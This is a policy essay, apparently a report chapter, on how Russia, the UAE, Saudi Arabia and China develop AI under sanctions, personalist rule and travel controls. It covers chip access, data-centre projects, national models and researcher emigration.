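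Sanctions have barred sales of Nvidia's main AI chips to Russia since 2022. Companies bought them through middlemen, but Novaya Gazeta found that these imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to a few dozen in 2026. Russia won't be able to make its own substitutes soon. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometer production, a 2011 technology, by 2030. Chinese chips are an alternative, though Chinese suppliers serve domestic customers first. The state bank VTB began installing Chinese chips in March 2026. In *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, an engineer told T-invariant that it was feasible to run finished models on them but much harder to create new ones.

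A rough calculation suggests that sanctions now limit Russia more than a lack of money does. Russian companies together budget $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware. In 2024 a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $300,000, so at ordinary prices $1.5 billion would buy about 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips, four times as many as High-Flyer reportedly started with. Some of the budget presumably goes to other equipment, and the chips would be spread among rival companies, but the companies probably planned to buy more than a few dozen smuggled servers.

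Even with free access to chips, Russia would be short of money compared with the leading AI developers. DeepSeek's second funding round alone raised about $15 billion, at least six times the hardware budget of all Russian companies combined. Russia's private investors also have less to offer than those elsewhere. Kiselev notes that in 2020 the country's listed companies were worth 45 percent of GDP, compared with 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States.

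The government doesn't make up the difference. *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект". И будет ли он суверенным?* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, says that AI receives 70 billion of the one trillion rubles in the federal digital program for 2025 to 2030. The 2025 budget alone gave defense about 13.5 trillion rubles. But that comparison doesn't show how much the war has held back AI, because cutting the defense budget would not have gotten Russia the chips that nobody was allowed to sell to it, and the savings might not have gone to AI.

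The effect of emigration is harder to judge. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the staff of Russian IT companies, were abroad and that most still worked for Russian employers. The figure includes programmers of all kinds, while a frontier laboratory might depend on a few dozen people. Some of those people would also have had reason to leave a country without chips even without the war.

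Russia was already far behind in AI before 2022. Fortune (2022) cites a Stanford count of fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers from Russia in 2019, against more than 2,000 from the United States and more than 1,500 from China. The count is clearly narrow, but the gap is too large for its method to explain. Sanctions and emigration can explain only why Russia fell further behind after 2022. Kiselev blames the earlier gap on weak property rights, courts that aren't independent and power concentrated in a small circle. He adds that research spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010.

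Sanctions, war spending and much of the emigration also result from Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, so they are as hard to separate from his rule as the invasion of Kuwait was from Saddam's. These losses are evidence that personalist rule harms technology, but not that Russian officials manage AI researchers badly, which is the narrower claim Hymans's theory makes.

### Does the state manage its laboratories badly?

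The clearest sign of bad management is at Moscow State University. Katerina Tikhonova, who is widely reported to be Putin's daughter, heads its Institute of Artificial Intelligence. T-invariant, relying partly on unnamed scientists, says that only a narrow circle may use the university's newest supercomputer, MSU-270. The computing center whose staff built the university's first three supercomputers has no access and learned of the launch from the news. According to T-invariant, the machine contains Nvidia parts that the university bought through a Chinese company under a fictitious brand, which may explain some of the secrecy. The arrangement still wastes scarce chips and shuts out the people best able to judge whether they are being used well.

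The FSB has had trouble too. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes, from leaked documents, an AI assistant that would have combined media monitoring with closed databases. The contractor never delivered a working system, though one failed contract is ordinary in any country.

Companies favored by the state have also disappointed. VK, which runs Russia's main social network, has lost more than 80 percent of its share value in five years despite state support and little competition. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads a rival software company, warned that the 2026 law would entrench a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real because companies with guaranteed government customers have less reason to match Qwen.

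Russian executives, however, have been able to object. A March 2026 draft of the AI law would have required developers to train sovereign models only on Russian data. Ukraina.ru reports that large companies thought this would make it impossible to build a language model, and UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* adds that even Rosneft, the oil company run by Putin's ally Igor Sechin, questioned whether the plan was feasible. The government gave way. But Sechin can object more safely than a frightened engineer like Iraq's Mahdi Obeidi could, and there is no evidence that researchers lower down can speak as freely as executives.

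The final law still pressures developers to restrict what their models say. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, argues that developers who want official status will make their models refuse sensitive questions as a precaution. This pressure probably explains little of Russia's lag, since Chinese laboratories also face political content rules and have come close to the frontier.

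Comparing Sberbank with Yandex doesn't isolate the effect of state ownership either. Sberbank's GigaChat seems weaker than its private rivals' models, but Sberbank trained its own model while Yandex started from Qwen, a Chinese one. A well-run private company that refused Chinese help might have done just as badly with the same chips. Bad management is evident in particular cases, but there is no way to estimate how much of the overall lag it caused, because no Russian laboratory has both good management and enough compute.

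### Why drones went better

Drones allow a closer comparison because some succeeded and others failed under the same sanctions. CSIS studied them using official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

Kronshtadt, a private company that depends on government contracts and works closely with state research institutes, seemed the most likely leader. From 2021 it promoted software that would let one operator direct a swarm of drones. CSIS found no evidence that such a swarm ever flew in combat. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drone, and specialists who took the wreckage apart found no sign of the advanced onboard computers that AI usually requires. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

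Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garages, from foam, plywood and commercial electronics. It reached the front by May 2024. Soldiers told the builders what went wrong, the builders changed the design, and the government paid for mass production only after that. The drone's range grew from 30–40 kilometers to as much as 80, and the latest version carries a more powerful computer that can track targets. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly."

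Russia has probably also used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists found that captured drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had a computer capable of running AI software. Ukraine might be tempted to exaggerate the threat, but its specialists also doubted a Russian claim that a Lancet drone had struck a Ukrainian sea drone autonomously. They told CSIS that video of the attack looked more like the work of a human pilot.

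The Molniya's history fits Hymans's argument well. Its builders controlled their own work, had users who reported failures quickly, and received state money after the drone had proved effective. But the comparison with Kronshtadt is imperfect, because its Orion is a large, long-range aircraft that takes years to develop, while the Molniya is cheap enough to lose.

Sanctions also limit Russia's small drones less than its data centers. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied more than half, including 57 percent of the processors. Most are ordinary commercial parts that many traders sell in small quantities, so exporters find them much harder to keep out of Russia than racks of Nvidia servers.

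Gaurav Kampani's question about why Iraq built missiles but not a nuclear bomb also applies to Russia, whose drones have done better than its AI models. This may be because developers soon learn whether a drone works, or because drones are easier to make under sanctions. Chatbots are weak evidence for the second explanation, because Russian models lag even though their developers also get quick feedback. Customers can compare Yandex's model with Qwen in an afternoon, and nearly half the traffic on Yandex's platform already goes to other models. The developers seem to know how their models compare, and mostly lack the hardware to improve them.

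## Can Gulf monarchies buy frontier AI capability?

Russia's AI companies have engineers but can't get enough chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have oil money and access to American chips, but few of their citizens are AI researchers, so both governments hire foreigners and partner with American companies.

Whether a Gulf monarchy can buy frontier AI depends on whether that means hosting, using or building it. A country hosts frontier AI if the data centers that run the best models are in its territory. It uses frontier AI if its companies and ministries work with those models, wherever the data centers are. It can build frontier AI only if people working for it can train such a model themselves. By late 2026 the UAE was using frontier AI and was close to hosting it on a large scale, but neither country had built a frontier model.

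### Royal owners and hired managers

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), he controls G42, the AI company that leads the country's largest data center project. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI companies at home and abroad. The government pays for the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, and founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), named after the president.

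Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the fund.

The ruling families hire experienced outsiders to run these organizations. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously built a mobile phone network for the Japanese company Rakuten. Eric Xing was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States before he became MBZUAI's president.

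No sheikh is publicly known to have chosen a model's design or training method. The rulers decide how much to spend, which companies to back and which foreign country to buy from. The choice of country affects which hardware engineers can use. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, so G42 had to give up Chinese equipment. Chinese officials similarly pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but the Emirati decision moved engineers toward the better hardware.

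The lack of reported interference is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Neither country has a free press, and foreign researchers whose residency depends on having an employer have a reason not to complain in public.

### How the UAE got its chips

The UAE began by publicly committing to invest more than $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosting the heads of American technology companies in a royal palace, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. In May 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, the two governments announced an AI partnership. Under the plan described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead a group of companies building a huge campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also had to pay for AI data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those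 it built at home.

The UAE could not immediately buy all the chips it wanted. The United States had required licenses for the most advanced ones since late 2023, although Angela Huyue Zhang's essay described the UAE's access as unrestricted. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cites reports of a pending deal for as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips. But after the campus was announced, American officials had no timetable and had not defined their security controls, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. Two of its sources expected the controls to forbid Chinese technology and restrict the employment of Chinese citizens on the campus. A laboratory under such a restriction would lose access to many of the world's AI engineers.

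In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers American export controls, moved the UAE into a favored group of countries. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* reports that the UAE is the only member that has not joined the international export control agreements, and that Saudi Arabia is not in the group. The official explanation cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran, and the bureau's announcement added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

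Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists who may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license: Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned corporations), eight American companies (including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle), G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42. G42 and Core42 have approval for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the expiry date as April 6, 2027.

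The company at the center of the UAE's national AI program depends on an approval that Washington can let lapse. Politics may also have influenced the terms. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX. The fund had earlier paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify about its security risks. The timing doesn't show that the payment led to the favorable treatment. A later administration might be less generous.

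American companies were doing business in the UAE before the rule changed. In 2023 G42 signed a $100 million deal with Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker, for a supercomputer to train AI. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in April 2024. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) puts Microsoft's total commitment to the country since 2023 at $15.2 billion, more than half of it for AI and cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2029.

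Gulf money also goes to AI developers. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for AI deals, and that state-backed investors from the region are significant backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders may gain profits and some influence, but they don't receive a model's weights or learn how to train its successor.

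### Plans and progress

Reports often confuse two Emirati projects. The UAE–US AI Campus is the whole development, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside it that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives Stargate UAE the capacity of the whole campus, while the Straits Times gives $30 billion as the price of the 1-gigawatt cluster alone. The estimate had risen by half since spring 2025.

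| Project | Announced capacity | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | Only part of Stargate UAE nearly complete; the rest likely to move to several sites |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW almost finished |
| Humain, all Saudi sites | More than 6 GW | Mostly planned |
| Humain at Neom | 360 MW | 100 MW under construction, opening in phases from late 2027 |
| Humain's program with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First 14 MW, about 6,000 chips, due to start arriving in late 2026 |

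The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE have stayed roughly on schedule. According to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, G42 expected in October 2025 to complete them by 2026 and gave no dates for the rest. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* cites a contractor's report from February that the structures were up. In June the Khaleej Times expected completion in the third quarter, but by September the developer was promising the fourth. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* called the phase almost finished.

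That phase is 4 percent of the announced campus and has less than a sixth of the capacity of xAI's site near Memphis. Electricity may limit the rest of the campus. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* found that American cloud companies already dominated the kingdom's data centers and that local efforts were less mature than G42's. Humain's first customer at Neom is Nebius, a Dutch company that has a preliminary agreement to take half of the first 100 megawatts. Nebius would use that capacity to serve customers around the world, so much of the site's computing may have little to do with Saudi AI.

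Some of G42's existing data center capacity is in the United States. SemiAnalysis lists a 10-megawatt site in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State.

### Iranian attacks on data centers

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Within days, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon designs its network so customers hardly notice the loss of one site, but the drones struck two of the three zones into which it divides its Emirati facilities, and Amazon told customers to consider moving their work elsewhere (Goel, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, 2026).

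In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles. Amazon could not restart several of its sites, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers permanently lost their data.

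These were ordinary cloud data centers, but Iran has threatened the AI campus too. In April its armed forces released a video showing a map of Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. No strike on the site has been reported, and an executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work there never stopped.

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, The Straits Times reported in September. Most of the campus beyond the first phase would probably become a network of smaller sites across the country. Officials were considering interceptors, underground buildings, and mountain bunkers for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

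Spreading out the data centers makes sense in a war but may make it harder to train a frontier model there. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier when they are close together. Answering users' questions is easier to divide between sites, so the new plan suits hosting models better than training them.

Foreign partners may also become more cautious. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers." Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the campus, said demand had not fallen, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

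### How good are the Gulf's own models?

Falcon was the Gulf's best attempt to train a leading model. In May 2023 TII's Falcon 40B reached the top of the open-model leaderboard at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. That September Falcon 180B scored slightly above Meta's Llama 2, and Hugging Face judged Falcon 180B to be between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT had launched with GPT-3.5 the previous November, so by that estimate Falcon was less than a year behind the frontier.

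But Falcon 180B took about four times as much compute to train as Llama 2, for a slightly higher score. TII rented the chips from Amazon. Over the next two years it released much smaller Falcon models, the largest with 34 billion parameters. These can be useful and cheap to run, but TII was no longer trying to match the biggest models. The open-weight models that led the rankings in 2026 came from Chinese companies.

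Zhang notes that Emirati firms may train on anonymized health records and data from state-backed industries. Such data can't explain much of Falcon's performance, because most of the model's training text came from the public web.

MBZUAI makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2 Think, released with G42 in September 2025, was a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its developers claimed that it matched much larger models at mathematical reasoning. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that about half the problems in one of the tests were also in its training data. The overlap may have been careless rather than deliberate, since the team had published enough for outsiders to find it. That December MBZUAI released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. It is better evidence of local skill than K2 Think, although it was still not a frontier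 model.

Saudi Arabia's main language model is ALLaM, which a government agency developed before Humain took it over. The developers made several early versions by training Llama 2 further on Arabic. ALLaM did well on Arabic tests, which matters to Saudi users but is weak evidence of its ability in programming or science. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told a conference in January 2026 that his country had shown it could build foundation models, and Cabral names K2 Think and Jais, an Arabic model from Core42, as its successes. These models show that the UAE can train and adapt language models, which few of its competitors doubted.

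Many of the people behind the UAE's models came from abroad. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2023 paper on Falcon's training text worked for LightOn, a start-up in Paris. By the end of that year, three of them had founded their own company there. MBZUAI has opened laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, so some of its researchers don't have to move to Abu Dhabi. This helps with recruitment but leaves part of the UAE's expertise outside the country.

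### Using American models

On November 2, 2026, Abu Dhabi's state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership with the emirate's crown prince present. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are to combine data on geology, drilling costs, shipping and prices, which separate teams now handle in separate programs. ADNOC expects to prepare field plans in hours instead of months. Human specialists will still make the important decisions.

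If this works, the UAE will have gained a great deal from frontier AI without building any. It has also invested in making its own data useful. ADNOC already runs a system with a 70-billion-parameter language model that draws on more than 50 years of company records. But the UAE doesn't need to host the data centers to get most of these benefits, because an oil company anywhere can buy access to OpenAI's models.

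Buying the best American models may make it harder to build good Emirati ones. SMIC improved partly because Huawei needed chips and couldn't get them elsewhere. ADNOC, the state oil company, could have been an equally demanding customer for TII or MBZUAI, but it has little reason to put up with their mistakes when it can use OpenAI's models. A state that wants its own laboratories to learn from customers might have to give its oil company a worse product for several years.

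The UAE also has less control over the campus than the location suggests. According to WAM's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will house American cloud companies, which will use it to serve customers across the region. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and OpenAI keeps its models' weights. The Emirati government could seize the machines in a dispute, but it would then need engineers to run them, a model to run on them and, within a few years, replacements from the United States, whose companies had just lost them.

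### Does foreign help benefit well-run projects more?

The UAE has received more foreign help with AI than almost any nuclear program did with weapons. It can rent or buy the best chips, hire people who have trained large models, and work with the leading AI companies. Hymans argues that foreign help mainly benefits projects that are already well managed.

The UAE's G42 and TII have achieved more than Saudi Arabia's Humain, though both countries buy from similar suppliers. This doesn't show that the UAE's projects are better managed, because Humain was founded only in 2025, two years after TII released Falcon, and Washington has treated the UAE better.

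China is a more useful comparison. DeepSeek and Moonshot had the same published research and open-weight models as the Gulf laboratories and worse access to chips, yet they came within months of the frontier. The Gulf laboratories had rich patrons and foreign partners but finished well behind, so foreign help can't be enough by itself. Hymans might attribute the gap to better management in China, but Gaurav Kampani's explanation, a shortage of trained people, fits at least as well, since the UAE has only about a million citizens.

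Both explanations could hold even if the Gulf's rulers managed their researchers well. TII seems to have had generous resources and considerable control over its work, two of the three ingredients of professional autonomy. The third is commitment to the project, and money may be a poor substitute for it. Iraq's scientists had more reason to work harder after the Osiraq attack than a French engineer in Abu Dhabi has after an Iranian missile strike, and the engineer can take a job in Paris instead.

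Still, hiring foreigners has worked much better for the UAE than it did for Juan Perón in Argentina. Perón had to judge Ronald Richter's ability himself, while Sheikh Tahnoun could choose companies whose products millions of people already used, and anyone could look up Falcon's benchmark score. Buying from established suppliers protects a ruler who can't judge the science, and light interference lets competent managers do their work. But the UAE's researchers could leave, and Washington could cut off its supply of chips. Neither risk matters much to a country that mainly wants to use AI, but in one that wants to build it, the departure of a few key people could undo years of spending, as Yugoslavia found after it sent its physicists abroad to train.

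## Can an authoritarian state keep its AI researchers?

The foreigners who train models in Abu Dhabi can go home when they like, but China's government has begun to decide when some of its own AI researchers may travel. Chinese researchers have become much more likely to build their careers in China, but most of that change came before the travel controls. The controls might keep the researchers they cover in China but discourage others from joining them.

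### What researchers can bargain with

A nuclear weapons designer had few possible employers, because private companies had no use for his most valuable skill and his government treated any foreign interest in him as a threat. Yugoslavia's nuclear scientists could leave, but only because they could do other physics abroad. An AI researcher who knows how to run a large training job, by contrast, can do nearly the same work for competing companies in several countries.

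This gives AI researchers bargaining power. If a state's rules don't restrain its leader, the threat of resignations could partly restrain him, because a minister who imposes a bad design may lose the people he needs to build it.

A ruler who wants to keep AI researchers can leave them alone, pay them more or stop them from going. If he leaves them alone, he gives up some control over a technology he cares about. Paying them more can be very expensive. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh puts the best American offers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Few people get such offers, but they are the ones he would most want to keep.

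Closing the border does little harm at first, but it takes away the researchers' bargaining power, which is one of the few restraints on interference in their work. Anyone thinking of coming home will also see that they may not be able to leave again.

Closed borders don't always ruin a project. Soviet physicists couldn't emigrate, and they tested a bomb four years after the United States did. But Soviet students couldn't leave either, whereas young Chinese researchers can still go abroad before officials take an interest in them.

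### More stay in China, but few return

Many of the AI researchers China trained used to work in other countries. MacroPolo (2019) looked at about 2,800 Chinese researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, over the previous decade. About three-quarters worked outside China, most of them in the United States. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* reports that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

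MacroPolo's talent tracker samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, whom it treats as roughly the top fifth of the field, and uses the country of their first degree to estimate where they come from. In the 2019 sample of 675 researchers, 29 percent came from China. Of those, 56 percent were at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) found that 47 percent of the 2022 sample came from China. Between the two samples, the share of all researchers at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, and the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent.

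The 2022 figures don't include the share of Chinese researchers who had stayed in China, but dividing the share of researchers working in China by the share who came from China gives a rough estimate. For 2019, this method gives 38 percent, almost the same as the true figure of 37 percent, because few foreigners worked there. For 2022, it gives about 60 percent.

Chinese researchers weren't necessarily leaving the United States. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 27 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019. In 2022 they made up 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That works out to about 16 percent of the whole sample in both years, and the conference accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022. China seems to have been producing many more researchers, most of whom found work at home.

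Sheehan and Zhuang also followed one group over time, because the two conferences sampled different people. They took the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in the 2019 sample and checked where they worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and five who became professors at leading Chinese universities. Even a low rate of return can therefore matter a great deal, though this group was already established in 2019 and may not resemble more recent graduates.

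### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's researchers seem to have returned from abroad much more often. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, to trace the affiliations of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just a year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of those were still there.

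The Hoover Institution's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) updates the study to seven papers and 356 people. Among those with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Of the people who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent had ended up in China.

The Hoover study's 70 percent is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's 10 percent because the two studies sample different groups. The Hoover study covers only contributors to DeepSeek's papers, so it leaves out nearly all the Chinese researchers who stayed with American employers. It shows where DeepSeek found its staff, but Sheehan and Zhuang's study is the better guide to how many researchers return to China.

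OpenAlex may also mix up people who have the same name. Its records list some DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company, which are unlikely places for people building language models. The finding that about half the researchers trained entirely in China would probably still hold despite some such errors, but the counts of small groups might be wrong.

### From travel advice to travel permission

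The first reports of controls on DeepSeek's staff came in March 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, and The Information then reported that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of important researchers. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says that the government took the passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the restriction. If the company acted alone, it was protecting its own secrets and not carrying out state policy.

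If a Bloomberg report is right, the Chinese state was clearly involved in restricting AI researchers' travel by May 2026. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, cites unnamed people who said that certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state companies in this way, but rarely people at private firms. Officials were reportedly choosing individuals by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

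In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), officials planned to extend the curbs to more people over time.

An exit ban is more severe than a requirement to ask permission. Since September 15, 2026, a regulation has let China's central government departments impose an exit ban on citizens who have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. People who harm national security while abroad can also be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect*.

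Chinese officials say that foreign journalists have exaggerated the regulation. The immigration authority told Global Times that the regulation would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). The lawyers 宋 and 管 agree that it creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country (*841 号令深度解读*, 2026).

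The regulation could still affect many AI researchers if the list of controlled technologies grows. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). People abroad could still use Chinese models online, but the controls would cover transfers of the technology itself. An engineer who explained a training method to a foreign colleague might then risk an exit ban.

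Employers face limits too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes foreign investment rules, in force since July, that limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad. Officials can act without these rules, as they reportedly did when they barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

### Do the controls keep people?

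Nobody has published a study of whether these controls keep researchers in China or discourage people from joining its leading laboratories. The Hoover figures suggest that DeepSeek's core team stayed together through April 2026, more than a year after the first reports about passports. Thirty-one people worked on all of DeepSeek's first five papers, and 31 worked on all seven. Anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five, so these are the same 31 people if the two studies counted people in the same way.

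But the controls may not be why the researchers stayed. They may have liked the work, and some may have already left, since a paper can credit former staff. DeepSeek has also lost staff to Chinese rivals, which travel controls don't prevent. This competition gives Chinese researchers some bargaining power, because they can move to another laboratory if a minister ruins theirs. In a country with a single state laboratory, researchers under an exit ban would have almost no bargaining power.

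The controls may do more harm among people they don't yet cover. Officials restrict researchers once they become important, so ambitious graduates have a reason to leave before then. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose earlier in their careers between staying home and going abroad. Walsh warned that researchers who return to China may not be able to leave again, which should matter most to people who have already built a life elsewhere. Restrictions on spouses and children make the decision to return even harder.

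These are predictions rather than observations. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident whose social media filled with worried posts about the September regulation, but that isn't evidence of what AI researchers decided to do. A better test would compare how often Chinese citizens return home after finishing doctorates abroad in AI and in less sensitive subjects. If the return rate fell from 2026 on for AI graduates but not for the others, the controls would be the probable reason.

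Before 2025, most Chinese AI researchers who stayed in China could have left, which was evidence against the prediction that scientists with options abroad will leave an authoritarian state. Low emigration since then is weaker evidence, because some researchers now need permission to travel.

The controls could achieve Beijing's aim even if they make China's laboratories somewhat worse. Officials seem mainly to want to stop American companies from getting Chinese technology, and keeping a few hundred people at home might do that. But researchers who miss conferences and visits lose touch with specialists abroad.

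### How welcome are Chinese researchers in the United States?

Researchers' bargaining power also depends on how welcome they would be elsewhere, and the United States has become less welcoming to Chinese scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long student visa delays after 2018, customs officers who searched researchers' devices, and a series of indictments, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the American government had racially profiled them. Pandemic travel bans also kept many people from coming or returning.

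American hostility and the growth of Chinese AI companies could explain why more researchers stayed in China between 2019 and 2022. Beijing's travel controls on private AI companies came too late to have caused the increase. The available figures can't separate the effect of American hostility from that of better jobs in China.

In September 2025 the Trump administration made hiring foreigners more expensive by imposing a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. A company that pays a researcher millions can afford the fee, but a university or a young start-up may not be able to. The fee therefore matters most for people early in their careers, whom China's controls mostly don't cover yet.

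China has also tried to attract scientists back through its Thousand Talents Plan, which from 2008 offered researchers abroad funding and well-paid posts. American investigators later looked for scientists who had hidden their links to it. The plan may have drawn some researchers home and made life harder for others who stayed in the United States. But Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of the established researchers remained there despite the Chinese offers and American suspicion.

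### Does training people at home solve the problem?

One objection is that emigration no longer matters much to China because it can train its own researchers. The DeepSeek studies support this, since more than half of the researchers with known affiliations had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. When a researcher leaves, the company can usually hire another capable graduate.

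The most experienced people are harder to replace. Only ten of DeepSeek's 31 core researchers had careers entirely within China, a smaller share than in the company as a whole. The 80 people with American affiliations were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. These figures suggest that China's best laboratories have benefited from people who could leave and come back. They don't show that American training made the researchers better, because older researchers have had more time both to collect citations and to go abroad.

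Training researchers at home also doesn't stop them from leaving. Someone with a degree from Beijing can take a job in San Francisco if the pay is good enough and they can get a visa. China has kept more of its researchers partly because it has companies that work near the frontier.

India shows that a large population isn't enough to keep AI researchers at home. MacroPolo found that nearly all of India's top AI researchers worked abroad in 2019, and that in 2022 only a fifth had stayed in the country.

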